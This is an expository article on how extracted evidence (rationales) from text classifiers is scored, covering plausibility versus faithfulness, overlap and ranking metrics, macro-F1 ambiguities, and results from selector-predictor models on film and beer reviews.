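# Measuring the quality of machine explanations: agreement with human evidence, faithfulness and accuracy in evidence extraction

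## What evidence extraction is and how it is scored

Evidence extraction is a natural language processing task in which a system reads a text, gives it a label, and identifies the words or sentences that support the label. The label may be the verdict of a film review, the truth or falsity of a claim checked against an encyclopedia article, or the effect of a treatment reported in a medical paper. Research papers usually call this evidence a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for these systems, defines rationales as snippets that support outputs.

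A short film review illustrates the task: "The plot is thin, but the romance was enchanting throughout." Its label is positive, and a person asked to highlight the evidence for that label might well mark "romance was enchanting". A system that outputs "positive" and extracts those three words gets both the label and the evidence right. If it outputs "positive" but extracts "plot is thin", the label is right and the evidence is wrong. If it outputs "negative" and extracts "plot is thin", the label is wrong, although the evidence gives it some support.

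Systems produce evidence in two main ways. In some, a selector picks words from the text, and a predictor sees only those words when it chooses the label. In others, the model reads the whole text, and an attribution method then scores every word by its importance to the prediction. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes the common ways of computing these scores: deleting or masking a word and measuring how the output changes, taking the gradient of the output with respect to the word's internal representation, or fitting a simple model that imitates the large one on variations of the text. Selectors produce sets of words and attribution methods produce rankings, so researchers need different metrics for each.

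An evidence extraction system labels each text and extracts words as evidence for the label. Accuracy is the share of texts the system labels correctly, and precision is the share of extracted words that people also marked as evidence. There is a trade-off when a change to the system improves one score but lowers the other, for example when accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90 while precision falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The definitions don't make this trade-off inevitable, and both scores can rise together. Neither score measures whether the model relied on the evidence it displays, which requires a separate kind of test.

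### Where human-marked evidence came from

Extracted evidence is usually scored against text that annotators have highlighted. Researchers first collected such highlights for another purpose. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected them to help classifiers learn from fewer labelled examples. A label marks a review as positive but doesn't show which of its several hundred words made it so. An annotator who has just read the review already knows, and can highlight those words with modest extra effort. For three of the four annotators timed in the study, marking both the evidence and the label took roughly twice as long as marking the label alone.

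The dataset contained 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database archive, half positive and half negative. One of the authors highlighted evidence in 1,800 of them, averaging about 8.5 phrases per review. The guidelines were to highlight words that would tell someone to see the movie or not to see it. Examples included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie".

For every highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that adds up a weight for each word and looks for weights that separate the two classes by a wide margin. In addition to the usual training, they required the classifier to be more confident about the original review than about each copy by at least a set amount, with a penalty wherever it fell short. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 held-out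 reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half of the training reviews, it reached 91.7%. The classifier did not extract evidence itself. With the same aim, Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, built a probabilistic model of how an annotator chooses phrases, so that a classifier could learn more from those choices. DeYoung and colleagues later included the film reviews among the datasets on which they score the evidence that systems extract.

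Data collected to help train a system can cause problems when used for scoring. The 2007 guidelines for annotators included the instruction "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." This was sensible for training, but a system scored against these annotations may lose precision for extracting a good phrase that the annotator skipped. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark part of the film reviews again, this time exhaustively.

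Zaidan and colleagues also tried deleting the highlighted phrases from the training reviews, and accuracy on whole test reviews fell. It fell further when they trained on the highlighted phrases alone. The second result partly reflects the mismatch between training on fragments and testing on full reviews, and the classifier was a simple one based only on which words occur. Still, it suggests that the unmarked text contains a good deal of useful information. A model that labels reviews accurately may therefore be relying, quite reasonably, on words that no annotator would have highlighted.

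A highlighted passage can also support more than one label. In the 2007 study, one annotator marked four passages as support for a positive verdict. Another annotator, who had misjudged the same reviews as negative, highlighted parts of those passages as support for a negative verdict. One passage that could easily be read either way began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

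### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. In evidence extraction, the usual measure of plausibility is overlap with human-marked evidence.

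Agreement with human evidence and faithfulness to the classifier can each occur without the other. Suppose the word "throughout" happened to appear mostly in positive reviews in the training data, and a classifier learned to label reviews by that word alone. It labels the ten-word review above "positive". The explanation "romance was enchanting" would match the human-marked evidence word for word but misdescribe how the classifier works. The explanation "throughout" would describe the classifier correctly but share no words with the human-marked evidence. The metric catalogue of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes that models may learn accidental correlations and may also find valid evidence that the annotators did not mark. It therefore classifies comparison with human annotation under plausibility.

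Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an added component that writes reasons for each prediction. The component is trained on reasons that people wrote, so its training rewards sounding like a person but not describing the model accurately. They also use a hypothetical example to show that a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. In it, an explanation colours words in the text by their supposed importance. The colouring falls on random content words when the model's output is correct, and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the colouring has no connection with how the model works.

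The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters most when someone acts on the explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

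Their argument implies that people cannot test faithfulness by looking at explanations and rating them. If people knew how the model reasoned, they would not need an explanation, and for the same reason nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance. Reference labels don't help either, since a method should be able to explain a wrong prediction just as well as a right one. DeYoung and colleagues accept in their benchmark that agreement with human-marked evidence does not establish that the model relied on that evidence. DFKI's catalogue makes an exception for artificial datasets, whose makers generate the labels by a known rule that allows only one valid explanation. Even then, anyone comparing the explanation with the rule has to assume that an accurate model has learned the intended rule rather than another that also works.

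What, then, do tests of faithfulness measure? Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the ones in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method whose explanations change while input and output hardly do is then unfaithful.
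- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other. One can then delete the supposedly important words and see whether the prediction changes.

The last of these assumptions underlies sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence falls when only the evidence is kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the evidence is removed. This assumption is also the easiest to doubt, because words can interact. Neither word in "not bad" is praise by itself, so scoring them separately can't describe their combined effect. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumptions without endorsing them. They add that an explanation is an approximation, so it must lose some information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given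 model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should aim for plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful, and concludes that aiming for it in AI explanations is an ethical issue. Sun treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility (whether the explanation helps users reach their goal) as complementary, and regards none of them as enough alone. The objection to aiming for plausibility seems strongest against free-written explanations, because extracted evidence consists of words from the text, and a reader can check whether they support the label. High overlap with human-marked evidence gives some assurance that this check will be quick, but no assurance about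 the model.

### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest overlap metrics treat evidence as a set of words. Let *tp* be the number of extracted words that people also marked, *fp* the number of extracted words that they did not mark, and *fn* the number of marked words that the system missed. Then:

evidence precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *fp*)

evidence recall = *tp* / (*tp* + *fn*)

F1 = 2*tp* / (2*tp* + *fp* + *fn*)

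F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. Suppose a system extracts five words from the ten-word review: "enchanting", "thin", "but", "romance" and "plot". Two of the five are among the three marked words, so precision is 2/5 (0.40), recall is 2/3 (0.67) and F1 is 4/8 (0.50).

How impressive a given F1 is depends on how large a share of the text people marked, so the scores for a short review and a forty-page court judgment are hardly comparable. In the ten-word review, a system that extracts all ten words has a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46, almost as high as the 0.50 for the five-word selection above. Three words drawn at random would have an expected F1 of 0.30. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when a model's scores carry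 no information, selecting everything gives the highest expected F1. The formula has no term for unmarked words that the system correctly left out, so selecting everything lowers F1 only by lowering precision.

People do not score 1 against each other either. Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators on the film reviews and counted a phrase as shared if two people's highlights overlapped at all, a much looser criterion than matching word by word. The most sparing annotator marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. Of the sparing annotator's phrases, 80.1% overlapped with something the thorough one had marked, but only 39.7% of the thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with something the sparing one had marked. Treating the thorough annotator as a system and the sparing one as the reference gives a recall of 0.80, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of about 0.53.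 The comparison left out reviews that the two had labelled differently. Much of the shortfall in precision comes from one person marking more than the other. The share of the thorough annotator's phrases that overlapped rose to 75.5% when Zaidan and colleagues counted overlap with any of the other three annotators.

Evidence precision can be low because the system extracted irrelevant words, or because it extracted relevant words that an annotator working quickly had left unmarked. Telling these cases apart requires reading the texts or having them annotated a second time, exhaustively.

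### Average precision, MAP and AUPRC

An attribution method gives each word a score. Computing F1 from these scores requires choosing a cutoff, such as the top three or top five words. Ranking metrics avoid this choice. They come from search engine evaluation, where they measure how close the relevant documents are to the top of the results. In evidence extraction, the text corresponds to the query, its words to the documents, and the marked words to the relevant documents.

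The precision at a given rank is the share of words from the top of the ranking down to that rank that people marked. The average precision for a text is the mean of the precisions at the ranks of all its marked words. Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of the average precisions over all texts. The Stanford NLP Group's information-retrieval textbook defines MAP the same way, but over queries instead of texts.

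Two rankings of the ten-word review show how this works. Asterisks indicate the three marked words, and the four words not shown rank lower in both.

| Rank | Ranking A | Precision so far | Ranking B | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enchanting* | 1.00 | thin | 0.00 |
| 2 | thin | 0.50 | but | 0.00 |
| 3 | but | 0.33 | enchanting* | 0.33 |
| 4 | romance* | 0.50 | romance* | 0.50 |
| 5 | plot | 0.40 | was* | 0.60 |
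| 6 | was* | 0.50 | plot | 0.50 |

Ranking A has the three marked words at ranks 1, 4 and 6, so its average precision is (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.67. Ranking B has them at ranks 3, 4 and 5, so its average precision is (0.33 + 0.50 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.48. A is clearly better by this measure, but B is clearly better by F1 if we take the top five words of each ranking as the extracted evidence. A's top five include two of the three marked words, for an F1 of 0.50, while B's include all three, for an F1 of 0.75.

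Both results are valid. They differ because average precision depends heavily on the top-ranked words, while F1 at a cutoff ignores order within the selection. B has the higher F1 only at a cutoff of five words. A has the higher F1 at one or two, and the rankings tie at every other cutoff. A paper that reports F1 at a single cutoff should explain its choice, since that choice can decide which ranking scores higher. Average precision also has a weakness, which is that a random ordering does not score zero.

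The precision-recall curve is another route to nearly the same number. One sweeps a threshold from the highest word score to the lowest, records precision and recall at each step, and plots one against the other. The area under the curve is the AUPRC, which DeYoung and colleagues report for methods that score words individually. NIST's *Evaluation of Ranked Lists*, a slide from the American standards institute's long-running programme for testing search systems, equates MAP with the area under the uninterpolated curve. As a formula for one text:

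average precision = Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ

where *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are the precision and recall at the *n*th threshold. Each gain in recall counts at the precision reached with it.

The qualification "uninterpolated" matters because some software joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area beneath them (the trapezoidal rule). According to the documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, this area differs from average precision and can be too optimistic. For the two rankings above it is lower, 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B, because precision just before a marked word is never higher than precision at that word, and the straight line averages the two. The area becomes too optimistic when scores are tied. If an attribution method gave all ten words the same score, the scores would contain no information, and the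 curve would have a single real point, with recall 1 and precision 0.30, besides its conventional starting point at recall 0 and precision 1. Average precision would be 0.30, but the area under the straight line between the points would be 0.65, higher than for ranking A.

Such ties can arise in ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations of text classifiers, which computes AUPRC by the trapezoidal rule and has an option that sets all negative word scores to zero. If a method gives negative scores to half the words in a text, this option leaves them all tied at the lowest score. Published AUPRC values are therefore comparable only if the code that produced them handles ties in the same way.

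### Two meanings of macro-F1

The term macro-F1 is confusing in this literature because it is used for scoring both labels and evidence, and it means something different for each.

For labels, macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores calculated for each class in turn, treating that class as the one to find. Suppose there are three classes with equal numbers of texts, and a model outputs the same class every time. Its accuracy is 0.33. For the class it always outputs, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.50. For the other two classes, F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.50 / 3, or 0.167, half the accuracy. Researchers choose macro-F1 so that rare classes count as much as common ones and a model gains little by ignoring them. Two papers that both report a label score of 0.60 may describe rather different systems if one score is accuracy and the other is macro-F1.

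Even for labels, "macro F1" can refer to two formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, as above, while others take the harmonic mean of the classes' mean precision and mean recall. The second figure is never lower than the first and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. In one of their examples, a two-class classifier is right on only 200 of 10,200 cases. One class has perfect recall and a precision of about 0.01, while the other has perfect precision and a recall of about 0.01. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so the first formula also gives about 0.02. The second gives 0.505, since mean precision and mean recall are both about one half.

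That is an extreme case, and the two formulas nearly agree when precision and recall are similar within each class. But Opitz and Burst also show two classifiers that the formulas rank in opposite order, with scores of 0.49 and 0.48 under the first formula and 0.50 and 0.55 under the second. They recommend averaging the class F1 scores and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) traces the second formula to a 2009 survey of metrics and lists several papers that use it. It finds the second formula harder to interpret than the first, though the score can be read as a measure of agreement between the classifier and an annotator.

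For evidence, macro-F1 is the mean of the overlap F1 scores of the individual documents. Lipton and colleagues call this per-instance F1 and reserve "macro" for the average over labels. A single F1 calculated from the pooled counts of all documents is usually called micro-F1. The code of ferret, which follows that of DeYoung and colleagues, computes both and returns the average over documents unless the user asks for the pooled figure.

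An example with two documents shows how macro-F1 over documents differs from pooled F1. In the first document, people marked one word and the system extracted exactly that word, so its F1 is 1. In the second, people marked nine words and the system extracted nine, of which three were right, so its F1 is 0.33. Macro-F1 is the mean of these two scores, 0.67. Pooling the counts gives four correct words out of ten extracted and ten marked, for an F1 of 0.40. Macro-F1 gives both documents the same weight, while pooled F1 gives the one-word document a ninth of the weight of the other. Macro-F1 is the more relevant score for how well the system serves a reader on a typical document, and pooled F1 for what share of the extracted words to trust. The difference between them will be largest in collections where the amount of marked evidence varies a lot between documents.

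Averaging over documents also requires choosing which documents to include. When a system predicts the wrong label, its evidence may support that label well but overlap with nothing that people marked, because they marked support for the correct label. An average over all documents then counts the label error again as an evidence error. DFKI's catalogue repeats a recommendation to score explanations only where the prediction is correct and reasonably confident. This is a fair way to isolate the quality of the evidence when measuring plausibility, provided that everyone compares systems on the same documents. Otherwise, a weak classifier that gets only the easy texts right may appear to extract excellent evidence. The restriction would be a mistake when measuring faithfulness, because it excludes wrong predictions, which are often the ones people most need explained.

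## Beer reviews: finding evidence without being shown any

Highlighting evidence takes annotators extra time, and most labelled text collections don't include highlights. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) presents a system that learns from labels alone to extract evidence. It trains two neural networks together, a selector that picks words from the text and a predictor that receives only those words. Human-marked evidence is used only to score the result. Many later papers use this system as their baseline, often on the same beer reviews, so there is a good record of where its label scores and evidence scores disagree.

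### The loss

For every word, the selector outputs a probability of picking it. A random draw from these probabilities gives a selection *z*, in which *z*ₜ is 1 if the selector picks word *t* and 0 otherwise. For a text *x* with true rating *y*, the cost of the selection is:

cost(*z*, *x*, *y*) = (pred(*z*, *x*) − *y*)² + λ₁ Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

Here pred(*z*, *x*) is the rating that the predictor gives after seeing only the picked words. The first term is the squared error of that rating. The second adds λ₁ for each picked word, and the third adds λ₂ for each switch between picked and unpicked words, so a phrase adds less to the total than the same number of scattered words.

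Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With that setting, picking "romance was enchanting" from the ten-word film review in the previous section adds a penalty of 3λ₁ for the words and 4λ₁ for the two switches, or 7λ₁ in total. Picking "plot", "thin" and "enchanting" also takes three words but six switches, for a total of 15λ₁. The scattered selection gives a lower total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 8λ₁.

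The training loss doesn't use words that people marked as evidence. Labels are enough for training because leaving out useful words raises the prediction error. The selector either keeps or drops each word, so the error can't be traced back through its choices, which is how neural networks usually learn. Lei and colleagues instead sample selections for each text, compute their losses, and adjust the selector to make those with lower loss more probable. But the loss doesn't distinguish words that explain a rating from other words that happen to let the predictor guess it.

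### Evidence precision on the beer reviews

The reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and give an overall score. The collection has about 1.5 million reviews, averaging 145 words each. The researchers rescaled the ratings from 0 to 5 stars to between 0 and 1.

Reviewers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others. The average correlation between two ratings is 63.5%, and the correlation between taste and the overall score is 79.1%. Lei and colleagues expected this to interfere with training, so for each aspect they trained the model on a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of that aspect. They left out taste because it remained too closely correlated with the overall score.

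The test set had 994 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspects it describes. Evidence precision is the share of the words a model picks that fall in a sentence about the right aspect. One baseline was a support vector machine, which picked the words and word pairs with the highest weights. The other was an attention model, a network that learns a weight for each word and takes a weighted average over the text.

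| System | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention model | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Selector, each word picked independently | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Selector, each pick depends on earlier ones | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Share of text extracted | 13–14% | 7% | 7% |

These figures are impressive for a system trained without highlights, but the test is fairly lenient. Any word from the appearance sentence, even "the", counts as correct evidence for the appearance rating, so the test shows that the selector found the right topic but not that it found the words expressing approval or disapproval. The table also doesn't report recall, and a selector can reach high precision by picking a few safe words.

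The best rating predictor that read the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087, equivalent to being off by about half a star. A support vector machine trained on the same amount of data had an error of 0.0154.

### The word budget

Raising λ₁ increases the penalty for each selected word, which indirectly limits how much text is extracted. Lei and colleagues varied it and plotted the rating error against the share of text extracted. The error came close to that of the full-text predictor with only a small part of the text. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) later reported a lower error in the same setting, using a selector that can learn without trial selections. But the models in Lei and colleagues' plot predicted all aspects at once, while the precision figures above come from separate models for each aspect, so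 the experiment doesn't give both error and precision for the same model.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, do give both. They retrained Lei and colleagues' design to classify reviews as positive or negative, at three budgets:

| Aspect | Text extracted | Label accuracy | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 79.7% | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
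| | 20% | 86.3% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| | 30% | 84.3% | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Aroma | 10% | 82.9% | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| | 20% | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| | 30% | 81.8% | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Palate | 10% | 84.7% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| | 20% | 82.6% | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| | 30% | 87.1% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Some of this movement follows from how much text is extracted. Judging by the scores, people marked about 19% of the words for appearance, 16% for aroma and 12% for palate. A selector that extracts 10% of the text therefore can't recall much more than half the appearance evidence, and one that extracts 30% can't have a precision above about 0.41 for palate. The amount extracted doesn't fully explain the drop in aroma precision between 10% and 20%. Precision could have stayed as high as 0.75 at 20%, but it fell to 0.44 while label accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Each row comes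 from a single training run, so small differences in accuracy may be noise.

Penalising every word also makes the budget hard to control, because the amount of text extracted depends on how λ₁ happens to balance against the prediction error. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, set the budget directly. The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing an input so that it keeps as little information as possible about the original and as much as possible about the label. Their version picks whole sentences, and its loss is:

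loss = E[−log *q*(*y* | picked sentences)] + β Σ KL(*p*ⱼ ‖ π)

The first term is the expected prediction loss, where *q* is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. In the second term, *p*ⱼ is the selector's probability of picking sentence *j*, π is the budget, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With π at 0.2, the divergence is 0 when a sentence's probability is 0.2, about 1.15 when it is 0.9 and about 0.18 when it is 0.01. This term therefore penalises deviation from the budget in either direction, whereas a penalty on the number of words always pushes the selector to pick less.

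The budget held in practice. On MultiRC, a collection of questions about short passages, Paranjape and colleagues set it to 25% of sentences and the selector picked 26% on average. A comparison method that penalised only selections above the budget ended up at 11%. On the beer ratings, the two scores moved separately:

| System | Rating error | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.015 | – |
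| Penalty on all picked sentences | 0.017 | 0.29 |
| Penalty only above the budget | 0.018 | 0.49 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.016 | 0.53 |

The information bottleneck had the lowest rating error and the best evidence of the three selectors. Of the other two, the one with the slightly lower rating error had far worse evidence.

On FEVER, where systems check claims against Wikipedia, a larger budget raised label scores but lowered agreement with the human-marked evidence, which is short. Still, a small part of the text can apparently support the label as well as all of it, if it is the right part. A predictor trained and tested on human-marked evidence alone scored 91.8 on weighted F1 (the average of the class F1 scores, weighted by class size), compared with 89.5 for a predictor that read everything and 84.7 for the information bottleneck. This comparison probably overstates how well human-marked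 evidence works, since people choose it to support a label they have already settled on, and their choice may reveal the label.

### Signalling the label through the selection

A selector can also reveal the label, because it reads the whole text and can predict the label and encode it in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. For our film review, the evidence would be "throughout". The predictor can get the label from the word's position, so accuracy can be perfect and the evidence as short as possible, even though the evidence explains nothing.

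This complicates the claim that selector-predictor models are faithful by design. The predictor relied on "throughout", the only word it received, but the system as a whole relied on the words that the selector read and left out.

Yu and colleagues found a less extreme case when they trained Lei and colleagues' system on the appearance passages of beer reviews. The system tended to pick colour words. In a positive review, it chose "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The system's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a predictor given the full text.

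They tried two changes. One was to have the selector first predict the label from the full text, then use that prediction when picking words. The other was to add a complement predictor, which predicts the label from the words left out. The selector is trained to keep the ordinary predictor accurate while making the complement predictor less accurate, which penalizes it for leaving out useful words. The results below are for appearance in the full beer reviews, where a predictor given all the text was right 87.6% of the time.

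| System | Accuracy at 10% of words | Evidence precision at 10% | Accuracy at 20% of words | Evidence recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1% | 0.86 | 83.9% | 0.80 |
| + complement predictor | 83.5% | 0.87 | 84.3% | 0.85 |
| Label predicted first | 87.1% | 0.68 | 87.5% | 0.60 |
| + complement predictor | 86.2% | 0.86 | 86.9% | 0.79 |

Predicting the label before selecting evidence recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the word budget and gave the highest accuracy in the table, but evidence precision fell from 0.86 to 0.68. Adding the complement predictor restored most of the evidence quality but lowered accuracy by about one point.

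Extracted evidence can also be checked without human-marked evidence, by testing how well the words left out predict the label. On the shorter appearance passages, the system that predicted the label first had an accuracy of 87.0%, and a separate predictor trained on its leftover words reached 85.8%, so most of the useful text was still outside the evidence. With the complement predictor in training, the system's accuracy was 85.3% and the separate predictor's was 73.6%.

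According to Liu and colleagues, the problem can start even if the selector has no skill. They removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so that it picked a more or less arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they seemed to contain little real sentiment. Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can create a correlation that isn't in the data. If it happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, and the selector is then rewarded for picking more of them.

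The experiment supports this only in part. The predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, so some of the 95% may be due to memorisation. The 58% may also be too low an estimate of what the fragments contain, because the predictor trained on full reviews was not trained on fragments.

Their fix is more convincing. It adds a third network, the attacker, which looks for words in each review that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to associate full stops with positive reviews, the attacker can pick full stops from a negative review. The predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative by giving each label equal probability. Evidence F1 improved in all nine combinations of beer aspect and share of text selected. The largest gain was for appearance with 10% of the text selected, where F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.58 and accuracy from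 79.7% to 82.8%.

On reviews of hotel service, the original system had an accuracy of 97.5% but an evidence F1 of only 0.34. With the attacker, accuracy was 97.0% and F1 rose to 0.47. A stronger underlying network didn't solve the problem. FR is an earlier repair in which the selector and predictor share part of their network. At about the same budget, its evidence F1 for appearance was 0.51 with a small recurrent network and 0.26 with BERT, a much larger model pretrained on general text.

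### Words about a correlated aspect

A selector can also pick meaningful words about the wrong aspect of the beer. If the label is a positive rating for smell, the sentence about smell is the right evidence, but the sentence about palate may predict the rating just as well. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) suggests that this may be because a beer from a good brand is likely to both taste and smell good.

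Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, show why accuracy can't identify which passage is the right evidence. Suppose the smell passage is favourable half the time, and that it and the overall comment each agree with the smell rating with probability 0.9. The palate passage follows the other two when they agree and is a coin toss when they don't, so it also agrees with the rating with probability 0.9. All three passages predict the rating equally well, so minimising the loss doesn't favour the one about smell.

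The passages no longer predict the rating equally well when the mix of beers changes. Suppose the smell passage is favourable in 60% of a second group of reviews. A favourable smell passage, the true cause of the rating, still means a positive rating with probability 0.9, but the probability changes to about 0.926 for a favourable overall comment and about 0.912 for a favourable palate passage.

Chang and colleagues turn this into a training method. They divide the training data into groups and use two predictors, one of which also knows which group a review belongs to. If that knowledge improves its predictions, the picked words don't have a stable relation to the label, and the selector pays a penalty. To make the test hard, they trained on reviews in which the aspects were most strongly correlated, the opposite of what Lei and colleagues had done. With 20 words of evidence per review,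 they found:

| Aspect | Lei and colleagues: accuracy | Evidence F1 | With complement predictor: accuracy | Evidence F1 | Chang and colleagues: accuracy | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 77.7% | 0.12 | 82.6% | 0.14 | 81.3% | 0.53 |
| Aroma | 78.9% | 0.34 | 83.0% | 0.36 | 81.9% | 0.43 |
| Palate | 77.1% | 0.22 | 79.8% | 0.23 | 80.5% | 0.48 |

The complement predictor gave the best accuracy for appearance and aroma but hardly improved the evidence. This makes sense because it penalises the selector for leaving out anything predictive, including the palate sentence, so the two failures need different fixes.

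In 2016, Lei and colleagues reported a precision of 0.96 for appearance while extracting about 14% of the text. Here, their design has a precision of 0.14 when extracting 20 words, which is also about 14% of an average review. Much of the original success probably came from removing the correlated reviews beforehand, though the setups differ in other ways, including a training set here of only 10,000 reviews and a rule that the 20 words must be consecutive.

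Evidence about the wrong aspect may still be faithful. If the predictor rates smell from the palate sentence, then showing that sentence accurately explains what it did, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. The low F1 then reflects a fault in what the model learned.

Their method requires groups that differ in the right way, which not every dataset provides. Other researchers have tried changing the training criterion. The usual one, maximum mutual information, favours the words that most reduce uncertainty about the label. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) instead examines the text left after candidate evidence is removed. Removing the words that determine the label changes how the remaining text relates to the label, while removing noise or merely correlated words doesn't. Selecting evidence this way improved overlap with human-marked evidence by up to 10.4%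 over recent variants of maximum mutual information.

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Wei Liu et al., 2025) goes further. It reports that the usual criterion has diminishing returns, so once the selector has found part of the evidence, it gains little by finding the rest. The paper's alternative ignores the final prediction and selects the parts of the input that the network can use, judged by the size of the internal representation they produce.

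### Training the selector and predictor separately

Joint training gives the selector and predictor the opportunity to develop a private code. It is also unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid it with a method called FRESH, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score each word with an attribution method, such as the classifier's attention weights or gradients, and keep either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
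3. Train a new predictor on the extracted words alone.

The attribution scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the evidence is meant to explain the predictor from the third step, which sees only that evidence. No reward passes from this predictor back to the selection, so nothing in training encourages a code. A code is still possible, because the first classifier has read the whole text and its scores may depend on the label it predicts.

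Jain and colleagues compared label macro-F1 over classes on five datasets, taking the better of the two ways of extracting words for the older system and the best variant of FRESH:

| Dataset | Text extracted | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
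| Film reviews (Movies) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH recovered about 90% or more of the full-text score on every dataset. It scored higher than the older system on all of them except AGNews and was more stable. On the film review sentences, the older system's scores with continuous passages ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across five training runs, while FRESH with attention scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82. Selector-predictor models therefore lose at least part of their accuracy because they are hard to train jointly, rather than because of the word budget.

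Jain and colleagues judged the evidence by using people in place of the predictor. For 100 texts from each of two datasets, three annotators saw only the extracted words, guessed the label, and rated their confidence and how readable the words were. The table gives the share of texts for which the majority guess was right.

| Evidence shown | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Human-marked | 0.99 | 0.87 |
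| Random continuous passage | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Lei and colleagues, continuous passage | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| FRESH, continuous passage | 0.92 | 0.69 |

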